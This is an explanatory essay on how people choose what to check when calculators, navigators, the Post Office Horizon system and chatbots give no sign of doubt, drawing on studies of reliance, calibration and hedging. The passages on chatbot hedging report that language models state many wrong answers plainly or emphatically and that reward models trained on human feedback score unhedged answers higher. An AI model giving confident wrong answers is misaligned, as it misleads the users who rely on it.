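# How people decide what to check when a source never expresses uncertainty

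## Relying on a source that never signals doubt

Many sources of information present every output in the same form, whether it is right or wrong. A calculator shows the result of a mistyped sum in the same digits as a correct one, a satellite navigator draws a bad route in the same coloured line as a good one, and an accounting system prints a false balance in the same column as a true one. A chatbot built on a language model, an AI system trained to produce text, often states invented facts in the same fluent prose as real ones. Anyone who uses such a source has to decide how far to rely on it and which outputs to check against something other than the output itself. A careful human adviser makes that decision easier by hedging, for example with "I'm not sure, but", which these sources mostly don't do.

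People do not easily notice errors from a source that never signals doubt. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave 240 undergraduates six arithmetic problems and an on-screen calculator. For half of the students, they programmed the calculator to add 15% to the answers to two problems, so it showed 60 instead of 52 for 1,994 minus 1,942, and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 divided by 12. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they re-entered the problem or overrode the display with the correct answer. Of the students who used the calculator, 20 of 94 did so on the subtraction and 8 of 109 on the division. Some of the others may have had doubts but not acted on them, which this measure would miss, but most still submitted a wrong answer to a subtraction that many could have done in their heads.

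Users of a navigation device often cannot do this calculation. In September 2026 Google Maps marked the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open, and sent drivers down a single-track country road. Loupia (2026) reported in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* that residents of three Perthshire villages could not get out of their homes, and deCourville (2026) described days of traffic problems in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*. Other navigation errors have had much worse results. In *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) collected 158 detailed news reports of catastrophic incidents involving personal navigation devices. Newspapers do not report uneventful journeys, so the collection cannot show how often such incidents happen, but it does show that people follow these devices into serious danger.

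The most serious case is Horizon, the accounting system that British post offices began to use in 1999. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), an official investigation, bugs in Horizon sometimes produced losses and gains in branch accounts that were "illusory rather than real". The Post Office treated the data as wholly reliable. Prosecutors used it as proof of theft or fraud, courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held thousands more liable for money that had never gone missing. Most of the people harmed had not chosen to rely on Horizon. The warnings came from people rather than from the system. Some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false figures, and postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had it.

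Chatbots make it harder to decide what to check, because one conversation can cover many subjects and run to many pages. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible falsehoods in a chatbot's answers and had 77 people use it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. To catch the falsehoods, participants had to rely on something other than the chatbot's tone.

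Saying that these sources "never" signal doubt is a simplification. A calculator shows an error message when someone divides by zero, and chatbots hedge some of their answers. But a notice under every chatbot answer saying that it may contain mistakes, though true, doesn't help people choose which answers to check. The practical question is how people decide what to check when warnings are absent or uninformative.

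### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on a source's output, while trust is an attitude towards the source. Lee and See (2004) argued for this distinction in *Trust in automation*, a review written with autopilots and industrial control systems in mind. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't allow it. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to switch it on, and a driver lost at night may follow a navigation system they distrust because they have nothing better.

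Asking people how much they trust a source is therefore a poor way to find out whether they use it well. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reached this conclusion in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, because someone can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. People's behaviour is better evidence, and it falls into four cases.

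| | The person accepts the output | The person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| The output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The output is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Lee and See give examples of over-reliance and under-reliance. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

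The table is simple to use in an experiment, where the researcher knows the right answers. Outside the laboratory, nobody can fill it in until the right answers are known. If someone accepts every output of a source that is right nine times in ten, the table will record over-reliance in a tenth of cases, even though accepting may have been sensible every time, given what the person knew. Over-reliance on a single output is therefore a description of the result and doesn't by itself show that the person chose badly.

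The table also counts as over-reliance any case where a person already holds a wrong answer and the source gives the same one, even though the source changed nothing. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people committed to an answer before seeing the advice, so that researchers could see who switched. This works less well outside the laboratory, where people commonly consult a chatbot or a navigation app because they have no answer of their own.

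### Calibration and discrimination

Relying well on a source involves two skills. Calibrated reliance means relying on the source about as much as its accuracy warrants. Discrimination means relying more on its right outputs than on its wrong ones, and a person can have calibrated reliance without it.

Lee and See drew a related distinction for trust. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the machine can do. It has good resolution when differences in the machine's capability produce matching differences in trust. They added specificity, which is how much trust varies between the machine's functions and from one moment to the next. A driver who trusts a navigator's street layout but doubts its live road closures has trust with high functional specificity. In September 2026, that driver would have had a reason to look for a second report on the A9, but a driver with one overall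 opinion of Google Maps would not.

Confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer, so its right and wrong answers carry the same number.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned the distinction into a measurement. They objected that the usual definitions can contradict each other. When a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little; yet if one looks at the individual decisions, most of the losses may come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying too much. Their own definition counts only the cases where person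 and AI disagree, and the reliance level is the share of those cases in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare four scores:

- R0, the score from always following the AI or always following one's own judgement, whichever does better.
- R, the score of an ideally rational person who draws everything there is to draw from the information in each case.
- Rm, the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
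- B, the real person's score.

The difference R − R0 is what good case-by-case judgement could add, and both losses are measured as shares of it. Reliance loss, (R − Rm) / (R − R0), is the share lost by following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss, (Rm − B) / (R − R0), is the share lost by following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a person and a source disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the source is right on 90 of them. Always following the source scores 90, so R0 is 90. If the details of each question would let an ideal reasoner see who is right, R is 100. Now suppose the person accepts the source's answer 90 times, which is the right number, but chooses those 90 at random. On average, 81 of the accepted answers will be right, and the person will be right on one of the ten rejected, for a score of 82. The reliance loss is zero, because someone who accepted the correct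 90 would have scored 100. The discrimination loss is 18/10, or 1.8 times the most that judgement could have added. The person would have done better to accept all 100 answers, because rejecting ten at random out of caution gives up nine right answers, on average, to correct one wrong one. When people can't tell a 90% accurate source's right answers from its wrong ones and can't check them, they should accept them all if the alternative is less accurate.

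Guo and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants did follow the AI too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their shortfall was discrimination loss. The size of that loss should be treated with caution, because the main calculation compares people with a reasoner who in effect has hindsight about each question, which inflates the benchmark. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a lower benchmark and their conclusions held.

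Discrimination does not always help this much. In another experiment that they reanalysed, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reasoner would have gained little by overruling it. Discrimination helps when the source is sometimes wrong in cases where the user, or a check available to the user, would be right.

### What the missing warning costs

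Checking is the usual way of getting discrimination from a source that offers none, and time for it is short. Take a user with 100 answers from a source, 10 of them wrong, and time for 10 checks. Assume that each check takes equally long and always exposes an error if there is one. (Whether a check is worth its cost is a separate matter, which depends on what is at stake.)

Suppose a source gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and the user can check only ten. If all the answers look alike, the user can do no better than pick at random. Ten random checks find one error on average and leave nine in place. About one time in three, they find none, which may falsely reassure the user. To find all ten errors by checking in random order, the user would have to check about 92 answers on average.

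A perfect warning signal would mark the ten wrong answers and no others, so the same ten checks would find all ten errors, nine more than without the signal. The user's effort and the source's error rate (the share of its outputs that are wrong) are the same in both cases, so the difference is due to the signal.

No real signal is that good. Researchers can extract confidence scores from language models, and they grade these scores by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A grade of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 is perfect. Yona and colleagues report that published results on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, though these come largely from models of the GPT-4 generation. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, checking the ten lowest-scoring answers in the example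 would catch two or three of the ten errors at 0.70, and four or five at 0.85. Either result is several times better than chance.

Using the same scores to discard doubtful answers without checking them is much more wasteful, because many of those answers are right. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with a score of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers.

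Users of a chatbot rarely see these scores. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge from a model's text alone how likely its answer was to be right, then compared their judgements with the model's internal probabilities. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and their judgements separated right answers from wrong less well than the internal probabilities did. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long superseded, so the size of the gap may not hold for current models. But the study shows that a system can contain a usable signal of its accuracy that doesn't reach the reader.

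When a source never signals doubt, a user can still draw on knowledge from elsewhere to decide what to check. Suppose that 20 of the 100 answers are dates, and that six of the ten errors are among them. A user who knows only from the source's track record that it is weak on dates, and spends all ten checks there, will find three errors on average, about as many as with a mediocre confidence score. But a mistaken belief can make checking less effective than picking at random. A user who wrongly believes dates are safe and spends all ten checks on the other 80 answers, which contain four errors, will find half an error on average, compared with one for random checks across all 100.

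## What people take an unhedged answer to mean

People learn what an unhedged answer means from talking to other people. A colleague who is unsure of a meeting time says "three, I think", so listeners take a plain "three o'clock" as a sign that the speaker knows. This works as long as speakers hedge when they are unsure. Calculators and accounting systems don't, and the language models that researchers tested in 2026 left most of their wrong answers unhedged. Many readers still take a plain statement from a chatbot as a confident one.

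### Confidence as a signal between people

The confidence heuristic is the assumption that more confident advice is better. Price and Stone, who named it in 2004, studied advisers who predicted whether shares would rise or fall, and argued that people make this assumption even when the adviser's record suggests otherwise. The assumption is often reasonable. In earlier experiments that Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) review in *Cheap talk and credibility*, advisers expressed the confidence they felt, and the more confident ones were often more accurate, though the link can be weak.

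A confident speaker who turns out to be wrong can lose this advantage. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues asked people to judge two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. According to an account in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day. They then found the unconfident witness more credible, since the mistake had shown that the other witness's confidence was a poor guide to when they were right.

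In further experiments with two opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. To explain this, they propose that people assume a speaker's confidence is a valid cue until they learn how well it matches the speaker's accuracy. After that, people judge the speaker by the match.

People often don't learn this, or would have to make an effort to. Sah and colleagues tested what happens in those cases. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, and could revise each estimate after hearing from an adviser. The researchers invented the advisers so they could set confidence and accuracy independently. Each adviser was either 95% or 30% confident on average, and was either right about all of the first five photographs or wrong about all of them.

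In the first experiment, 184 people learned the true weight after each of these photographs. They rated advisers who were confident and wrong the least credible, at 2.23 on average, compared with 2.84 for advisers who were unconfident and wrong. Among advisers who were right, they rated the confident ones slightly more credible (4.00 against 3.67). This pattern agrees with the witness experiments.

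The second experiment, with 377 people, varied the feedback. People who got no feedback moved 93% of the way from their own estimate to a confident adviser's, but only 60% of the way to an unconfident adviser's. The adviser's accuracy made no difference, because these people had no way to learn whether the adviser was right.

Another group could buy feedback on the adviser for one lottery ticket per photograph, when they could earn at most two tickets on each. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident adviser. They bought no more of it when the adviser was wrong than when the adviser was right. The feedback came after the final estimate, so people could use it to learn about the adviser but not to check that estimate. Still, they scrutinized confident advisers less. Among people who never bought feedback, a confident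 adviser moved estimates 83% of the way toward the advice and an unconfident one 42%. Among those who did buy it, the adviser's confidence made no difference, although the buyers may have been more careful people to begin with.

These advisers stated their confidence as a percentage. An unhedged answer includes no statement of confidence, and what a listener can conclude from that depends on the source.

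### When the absence of a hedge is evidence

An unhedged answer is reassuring only if the source would probably have hedged a wrong one. The table illustrates this with three sources that each give 1,000 answers and get 900 right.

| How the source hedges | Unhedged and right | Unhedged and wrong | Share of unhedged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 80% of its errors and 5% of its right answers | 855 | 20 | 97.7% |
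| 10% of its answers, at random | 810 | 90 | 90% |

Only 20 of the second source's 875 unhedged answers are wrong, so a reader can worry much less about them. With the first source, the lack of a hedge adds nothing to what the reader already knew, that nine answers in ten are right. The third source hedges quite often, but it hedges right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its unhedged answers are also no more reliable than its answers overall.

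In general, write *a* for the source's accuracy, *w* for the share of its wrong answers that it hedges, and *r* for the share of its right answers that it hedges. The share of unhedged answers that are right is then

a(1 − r) / [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)(1 − w)].

The calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that an unhedged answer is right are the ordinary odds, a/(1 − a), multiplied by (1 − r)/(1 − w). For the second source, the ordinary odds are 9 to 1 and the multiplier is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, so the odds become nearly 43 to 1. When w equals r, the multiplier is 1 and the absence of a hedge carries no information. This is the case for a source that never hedges, since both are zero.

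Reading the first source's unhedged answers as if they came from the second is a serious mistake. A reader who does this expects about 23 errors in 1,000 answers but gets 100. The reader also has no hedges to help choose what to check, whereas the second source's 125 hedged answers contain 80 of its 100 errors.

A source that never hedges can still be a good one. If it is right 99% of the time, its plain answers are more reliable than the second source's, but the reader has to learn that accuracy rate from somewhere else.

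Readers also have to do the calculation separately for each kind of error, because a source may warn about one kind and not another. A spelling checker underlines "teh" but may miss "form" where the writer meant "from", so a page without underlining is good evidence that it has no misspellings like "teh" but poor evidence that every word is the one the writer meant.

### How readers take plain statements from a chatbot

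The best-known measurements come from Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Their findings about the models are dated, since they tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions. When the researchers asked only the questions, almost none of the answers expressed certainty or doubt (5% according to the paper's text, 0% according to its table). When they asked the models to say how certain they were, most of the models used emphatic phrases such as "I am confident" more often than hedges, and 47% of the answers with emphatic phrases were wrong.

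Their finding about readers has held up better over time. In a game, they showed 25 people in the United States questions about the capitals of little-known countries, each with the opening words of a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's...", but not the name of the city. For each question, participants chose either to rely on Marvin or to look up the capital later. They relied on Marvin 89% of the time after emphatic openings, 86% after plain ones such as "The answer is", and about 10% after hedges. Mild assurances led to less reliance than plain openings did, with 72% for "I'm fairly confident it's" and 44% for "I think it's".

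People treated a plain statement almost exactly like an emphatic one. But each participant saw 106 openings, most of which contained a hedge or an assurance, so they could see that Marvin hedges. It makes sense to take a plain statement from such a source as a confident one. The game does not show that people would do the same with a source they had never seen hedge.

An experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, comes closer to that situation. They gave people eight yes-or-no medical questions that were too hard for most people to answer unaided, and let them use any resources they liked. One group of 104 also saw unhedged AI answers based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong. On those four questions, this group submitted the correct answer 33% of the time, compared with 65% for a group that saw no AI answers and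 mostly searched the internet. Participants who saw the AI's answers rated their confidence in them at 3.95 out of 5, though the answers were no more accurate than guessing.

These people had never seen this system hedge, and most of them accepted its errors anyway. The experiment doesn't show how much the missing hedges contributed, since the answers were also fluent and detailed and came with links, which can persuade by themselves. Some participants may also have formed expectations from using chatbots that do sometimes hedge. The experiment does show that people don't become wary of a source merely because it never expresses doubt, at least within eight questions.

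A chatbot may also leave out a hedge for reasons unrelated to how reliable its answer is. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to training on human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers roughly as those people would, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Zhou and colleagues tested one publicly available reward model on questions about capitals. On average, it scored plain statements at 4.03, emphatic ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86. In the data sets used to train it, hedges were slightly more common in the texts people rejected than in those they chose.

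Training of this kind pushes a model to answer without hedging even when it is likely to be wrong. In the calculation above, this lowers the share of errors that the model hedges, which weakens the evidence readers think they get from an unhedged answer.

The Marvin game used only English. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) repeated it with bilingual speakers in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. For each of French, German and Japanese, 45 people each saw 30 questions in that language and 30 in English. After emphatic openings, participants relied on the AI 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure is well below the 89% in the original game, so neither number should be treated as fixed. Participants relied on plain statements somewhat less in French and German than in English.

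The same people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely use expressions like "I think" and "maybe", so a hedge in Japanese is weaker evidence that the speaker doubts the answer. Language models also hedge often in Japanese. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to include some expression of certainty or doubt, 59% of the expressions it produced in Japanese were hedges, while those in German and Mandarin were mostly emphatic. Readers discounted much of this caution in Japanese, so a developer who counted hedges would overestimate how cautious the answers seemed to them.

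The models' emphatic answers were also unreliable. GPT-4o got 11% of them wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin, and the smaller of two Llama models got about half wrong across the five languages that the researchers tested. These models are old too, and prompting for expressions of certainty produces more such expressions than ordinary users see.

### How often the models of 2026 hedge

The most direct evidence on newer models comes from *Wrong with Confidence*, by Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026). In May 2026 they tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download: two of Google's Gemma models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super. They asked each model 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for instance, became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They did not ask the models to say how sure they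 were, so any hedging was unprompted.

When questions were complete, the models failed to answer in only 12 of 710 cases. When the key detail was missing, 34% of responses were requests for clarification or refusals. The other 471 were answers, and 52% of them were wrong. Only 27 of the 471 mentioned the missing detail or stated the assumption behind the answer.

Across both versions of the questions, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. These shares somewhat overstate how many wrong answers were stated plainly, because the raters counted phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges, but not "likely" or "generally". The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging.

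Hedged answers from these models were wrong 64% of the time, so a hedge was a reason for suspicion. The lack of a hedge was little reassurance, because unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time, compared with about 44% for all answers. Wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence scores extracted from older models usually reach 0.70 to 0.85.

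These were hard questions, half of them deliberately incomplete, so the error rates are a poor guide to everyday use. But the hedging rates can go into the earlier calculation. If a source that is right 90% of the time hedged 24.7% of its errors and 11.1% of its right answers, its unhedged answers would be right 91.4% of the time. It would hedge about 125 answers in 1,000, the same number as the source whose plain answers were right 97.7% of the time, but it would hedge only 25 of the 100 errors instead of 80. Telling such a model to hedge more would not help readers much unless a larger share of its hedges fell on wrong answers.

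Other work from 2026 is mixed on how well hedges track errors. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on MRI physics and scanner operation, looked for hedges in 5,460 free-text answers from four models. The hedges predicted errors no better than chance, with a score of about 0.50 for every model. The models in the benchmark included commercial ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the weakness is not confined to open-weight models.

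*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports a better result, from a system built to have a model state separately what it can say "as far as I know". With a Qwen model, these statements were right 80% of the time when the model wrote that it was confident, 42% when it wrote "I believe" or "likely", and 28% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly". A Llama model showed the same order. The wording tracked accuracy when it was present, but it was missing from 67% of the Qwen model's answers and 29% of the Llama model's.

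The Qwen model's plain answers were right 59% of the time, slightly less often than its answers overall, which were right about 62% of the time. The Llama model's plain answers were right 61% of the time, against about 60% overall. People took Marvin's plain answers to be as good as confident ones, and a reader who did the same with either model would have been badly wrong. When a source sometimes expresses confidence, a plain answer can be a mild warning, but readers don't seem to notice it.

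*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how language models communicate risk, cites earlier research in which models tended to give helpful, decisive answers rather than express doubt. It also cites work in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that phrases such as "I think" often don't reflect a model's internal confidence.

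None of these studies covers the leading commercial models of late 2026, which may hedge more often, or more selectively on answers that are likely to be wrong. To find out, researchers would have to measure how often these models hedge their wrong answers and how often they hedge their right ones. A total count of hedges, or an impression that a chatbot has become more modest, would not be enough.

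### What changes when a source displays doubt

People can make good use of reliable hedges. In another version of the Marvin game, Zhou and colleagues had Marvin hedge all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, and told participants after each question whether Marvin had been right. Over 50 questions, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. With another group, Marvin gave five confidently worded wrong answers among the first 20 questions, then matched its wording to its accuracy. That group made the right choice on only 86% of the later questions.

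Real hedges are far less reliable than this, so it matters how people respond to poor ones. In two further groups of their medical experiment, Kim and colleagues had the system hedge a random half of its answers, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to be hedged. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems...".

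First-person hedges lowered participants' agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the accuracy of their final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges changed both figures in the same direction, but the changes could have been due to chance. The group without any AI answers was the most accurate, at 74.2%, which is not surprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

Participants seem to have gained by checking other sources, since the hedges were placed at random and couldn't show them which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. One participant described how they treated unhedged answers: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." Half of the unhedged answers were correct.

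People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system in future, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 against 3.25 for the group that saw none. A company that wants people to come back therefore has a reason to avoid hedges, even if they make users more accurate.

Random hedges may not help with a more accurate source. When the AI was wrong, participants in the first-person group were correct 52.0% of the time if it hedged and 43.6% if it didn't. When it was right, hedging lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. The gain outweighs the loss when half of the answers are wrong. But if the same effects held for a source that is right 90% of the time, hedging 100 answers would help people avoid fewer than one of its ten errors and cause them to make nearly three new ones. These rough figures come from an exploratory analysis, but they illustrate why a more accurate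 source needs to hedge more selectively.

If people see a system hedge some answers, they have a better reason to trust the ones it doesn't hedge, so any error it fails to hedge may become more convincing. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found a hint of this. When an AI partner hedged according to its own estimate of uncertainty, people accepted 62% of the errors it failed to hedge, compared with 56% when it didn't hedge at all. They also accepted fewer of the right answers that it hedged by mistake, 49% instead of 87%. But the study found no statistically significant differences between the two conditions.

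Kim and colleagues' results suggest, if anything, that hedging some answers makes errors in the unhedged ones less dangerous. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people who saw first-person hedges on other answers were correct 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge. Perhaps seeing a few hedges made them more careful in general. The figure was also 33% for people who saw impersonal hedges, so those hedges made no difference. The two figures in each comparison come from separate statistical models, which makes small differences hard to interpret. The idea that partial hedging makes the remaining errors more dangerous is plausible but so far unproven.

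Hedging a whole answer is a blunt tool, because one answer can contain ten claims of which only one is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed marks work better. They gave 192 people eight medical questions of the kind that Kim and colleagues had used, with answers from GPT-4o mini, again half of them wrong. A quarter of the participants saw the answers without marks. The others saw one of three displays:

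- a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, which the researchers got by asking the model for it;
- a diagram of the steps in the argument, with an uncertainty score for each;
- the text with individual words shaded in red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

The shading raised people's rate of agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The increase was about six percentage points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the shading did not help people tell the difference. One reason may be that a word's probability is a poor measure of doubt about a fact. A model can give a word a low probability because several other words would have done as well. People may also have assumed that the unshaded words were reliable, just as they might assume an unhedged answer is, but the experiment did not test this.

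The diagram of steps did not change agreement, but it led people to check less. They clicked on the links in 32% of cases, compared with 56% without marks, and ran a web search in 25% of cases, compared with 34%. Some participants seem to have used the display as a substitute for outside evidence. One said they had checked nothing because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

However, the searches that people skipped when they saw the diagram were mostly on answers that were right. They ran a search for 16% of the AI's right answers and 34% of its wrong ones, and the second figure matches the overall rate in the group without marks. A display that does this saves effort and leaves few extra errors unchecked, so the diagram may have been better than the overall fall in checking suggests. But it did not help people reject errors. They accepted 52% of the AI's wrong answers, the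 same as the group without marks.

None of the displays made people reliably more accurate. The group without marks got 65.7% of the questions right, and the other three groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%, differences small enough to be chance. With 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The marks were probably a large part of the reason. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used typical uncertainty scores without selecting good ones, and such scores are often low even when the answer is wrong.

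## How an answer's content and presentation make it seem reliable

When an answer's tone doesn't indicate whether it is right, people look for other clues in the answer. They consider whether it fits what they already believe. They also notice how smoothly it reads, how long it is, whether it looks finished and whether it cites anything.

Each of these cues, like a missing hedge, is evidence that an answer is right only if it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. If a chatbot attaches citations to 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, a citation triples the odds that an answer is right. Fluent prose written by a person is probably some evidence of accuracy, because people who write fluently about a subject have often studied it. Language models write fluently about almost everything, so their fluency is much weaker evidence.

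### Judging a source by how plausible its claims are

Comparing a source's past outputs with what turned out to be true is the most dependable way to find out how accurate it is. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, give the example of a new pregnancy test, which its makers can try on many women, comparing the results with the eventual outcomes. This works only if the same kind of outcome occurs repeatedly and someone can observe it. A juror hears a witness speak about one event and may never learn what happened. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is often in a similar position.

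The juror can judge the witness by how plausible the testimony is. If a stranger says that the Earth is flat, a listener should become very slightly more inclined to believe it and much less inclined to trust the stranger. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann set out a mathematical version of this idea in 2003. In their model, a listener has one belief about the claim and another about the source, and revises both after each report using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A reliable source reports the truth, and an unreliable one answers at random.

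Here is an example in which, to be more realistic, even a reliable source is right only 95% of the time. The listener starts by giving the source a 0.80 chance of being reliable. The source then answers "yes" to a question where the listener had given "yes" a 10% chance. A reliable source could have said this because it was true (0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095) or by mistake (0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045), which makes 0.14 in total. An unreliable source says "yes" half the time. The chance that the source is reliable is now

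(0.80 × 0.14) / (0.80 × 0.14 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.112 / 0.212 = 0.53.

If the listener had given "yes" a 90% chance, a reliable source would have said "yes" with probability 0.86, and the same calculation gives 0.87.

| Chance the listener gave the claim before the report | Chance of the claim after the report | Chance that the source is reliable after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.53 |
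| 50% | 86% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 98% | 0.87 |

The surprising report lowers the listener's trust in the source much more than the expected one raises it. The surprising report is still persuasive, since the listener now thinks the claim is about four times as likely as before, though still more likely false than true. A report on a question where the listener had no view does not change their trust in the source.

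What a speaker says can change how reliable people think the speaker is. In an experiment in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate the reliability of various speakers from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim by each. One speaker was Michael, described to some participants as a clinical nurse specialist and to others as a drug addict. For a severe cough, he recommended either drinking plenty of fluids, which people expected, or Valium, which they didn't. Expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered them by about 1.12. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 other people, expected claims had much the same effect, but the drop after unexpected claims was only about 0.2 points and could have been due to chance.

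In two companion experiments, people became less convinced of a claim when they learned that an unreliable speaker had made it. Bovens and Hartmann's model doesn't allow for this, because it treats an unreliable source's claims as random, and a random claim gives no reason to believe the opposite. Some people apparently take an untrustworthy source's claim as evidence that the claim is false.

People also judge AI advice by its plausibility. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 American adults health advice that supposedly came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some of the advice matched common expectations. The rest was accurate but counterintuitive, such as endorsing full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates for someone trying to lower their cholesterol. On a five-point scale, participants rated the credibility of the intuitive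 advice at 3.46 and the counterintuitive advice at 3.12. This gap was about as large as that between the human nurse (3.53) and ChatGPT (3.21), and it did not differ significantly between sources. People who mark down accurate advice because it is surprising can end up relying on it too little.

### When plausibility is a good guide

Judging a source by its claims works when the listener's own beliefs are accurate enough. Merdes (2018) simulated this strategy in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* and found that with good background knowledge it can do better than a fixed guess about the source's accuracy, but that it fails systematically in unfavourable conditions. An accountant who finds monthly sales of £4 million in a village café's ledger has an excellent reason to distrust it, but a tourist who doesn't know how long a mountain road takes has no such reason to distrust a navigator's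 estimate.

A listener doesn't always need to know exactly how good a source is. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) found that people who misjudge the quality of their evidence can still reach accurate beliefs under some conditions, but that under others no strategy helps. In a later paper, they explain that someone with a lot of evidence can approach the truth despite misjudging its quality, as long as the pieces are independent and the person is right about which side each one supports. Several answers from the same chatbot are unlikely to be independent.

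The strategy's weakness is that it rewards sources for agreeing with the listener. Suppose two people hear the same claim from the same source, and beforehand one thought it 90% likely to be true and the other 10%. If both started with a trust of 0.80 in the source, the first ends at 0.87 and the second at 0.53. If the source then says "yes" to a question on which both are undecided, the first will think that answer 89% likely to be right and the second 74%. Neither has found out whether the original claim was true. If it was false, the first person now trusts the source more because it made a mistake they shared.

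Hahn and colleagues simulated a population in which some people adjusted their trust in a source according to how well its claims fitted their beliefs, and others always assumed that a source was right 66% of the time. The two groups' beliefs were about equally accurate, so adjusting trust barely improved accuracy. But the group that adjusted its trust was more likely to split, with some members almost certain that a claim was true and others almost certain that it was false. This happened even though everyone started undecided and had no motive except accuracy. It also happened when people did not talk to each other, and communication made it worse, especially in larger networks. Simulated people are much simpler than real ones, so the result identifies a possible cause of polarisation but does not show how much polarisation it explains.

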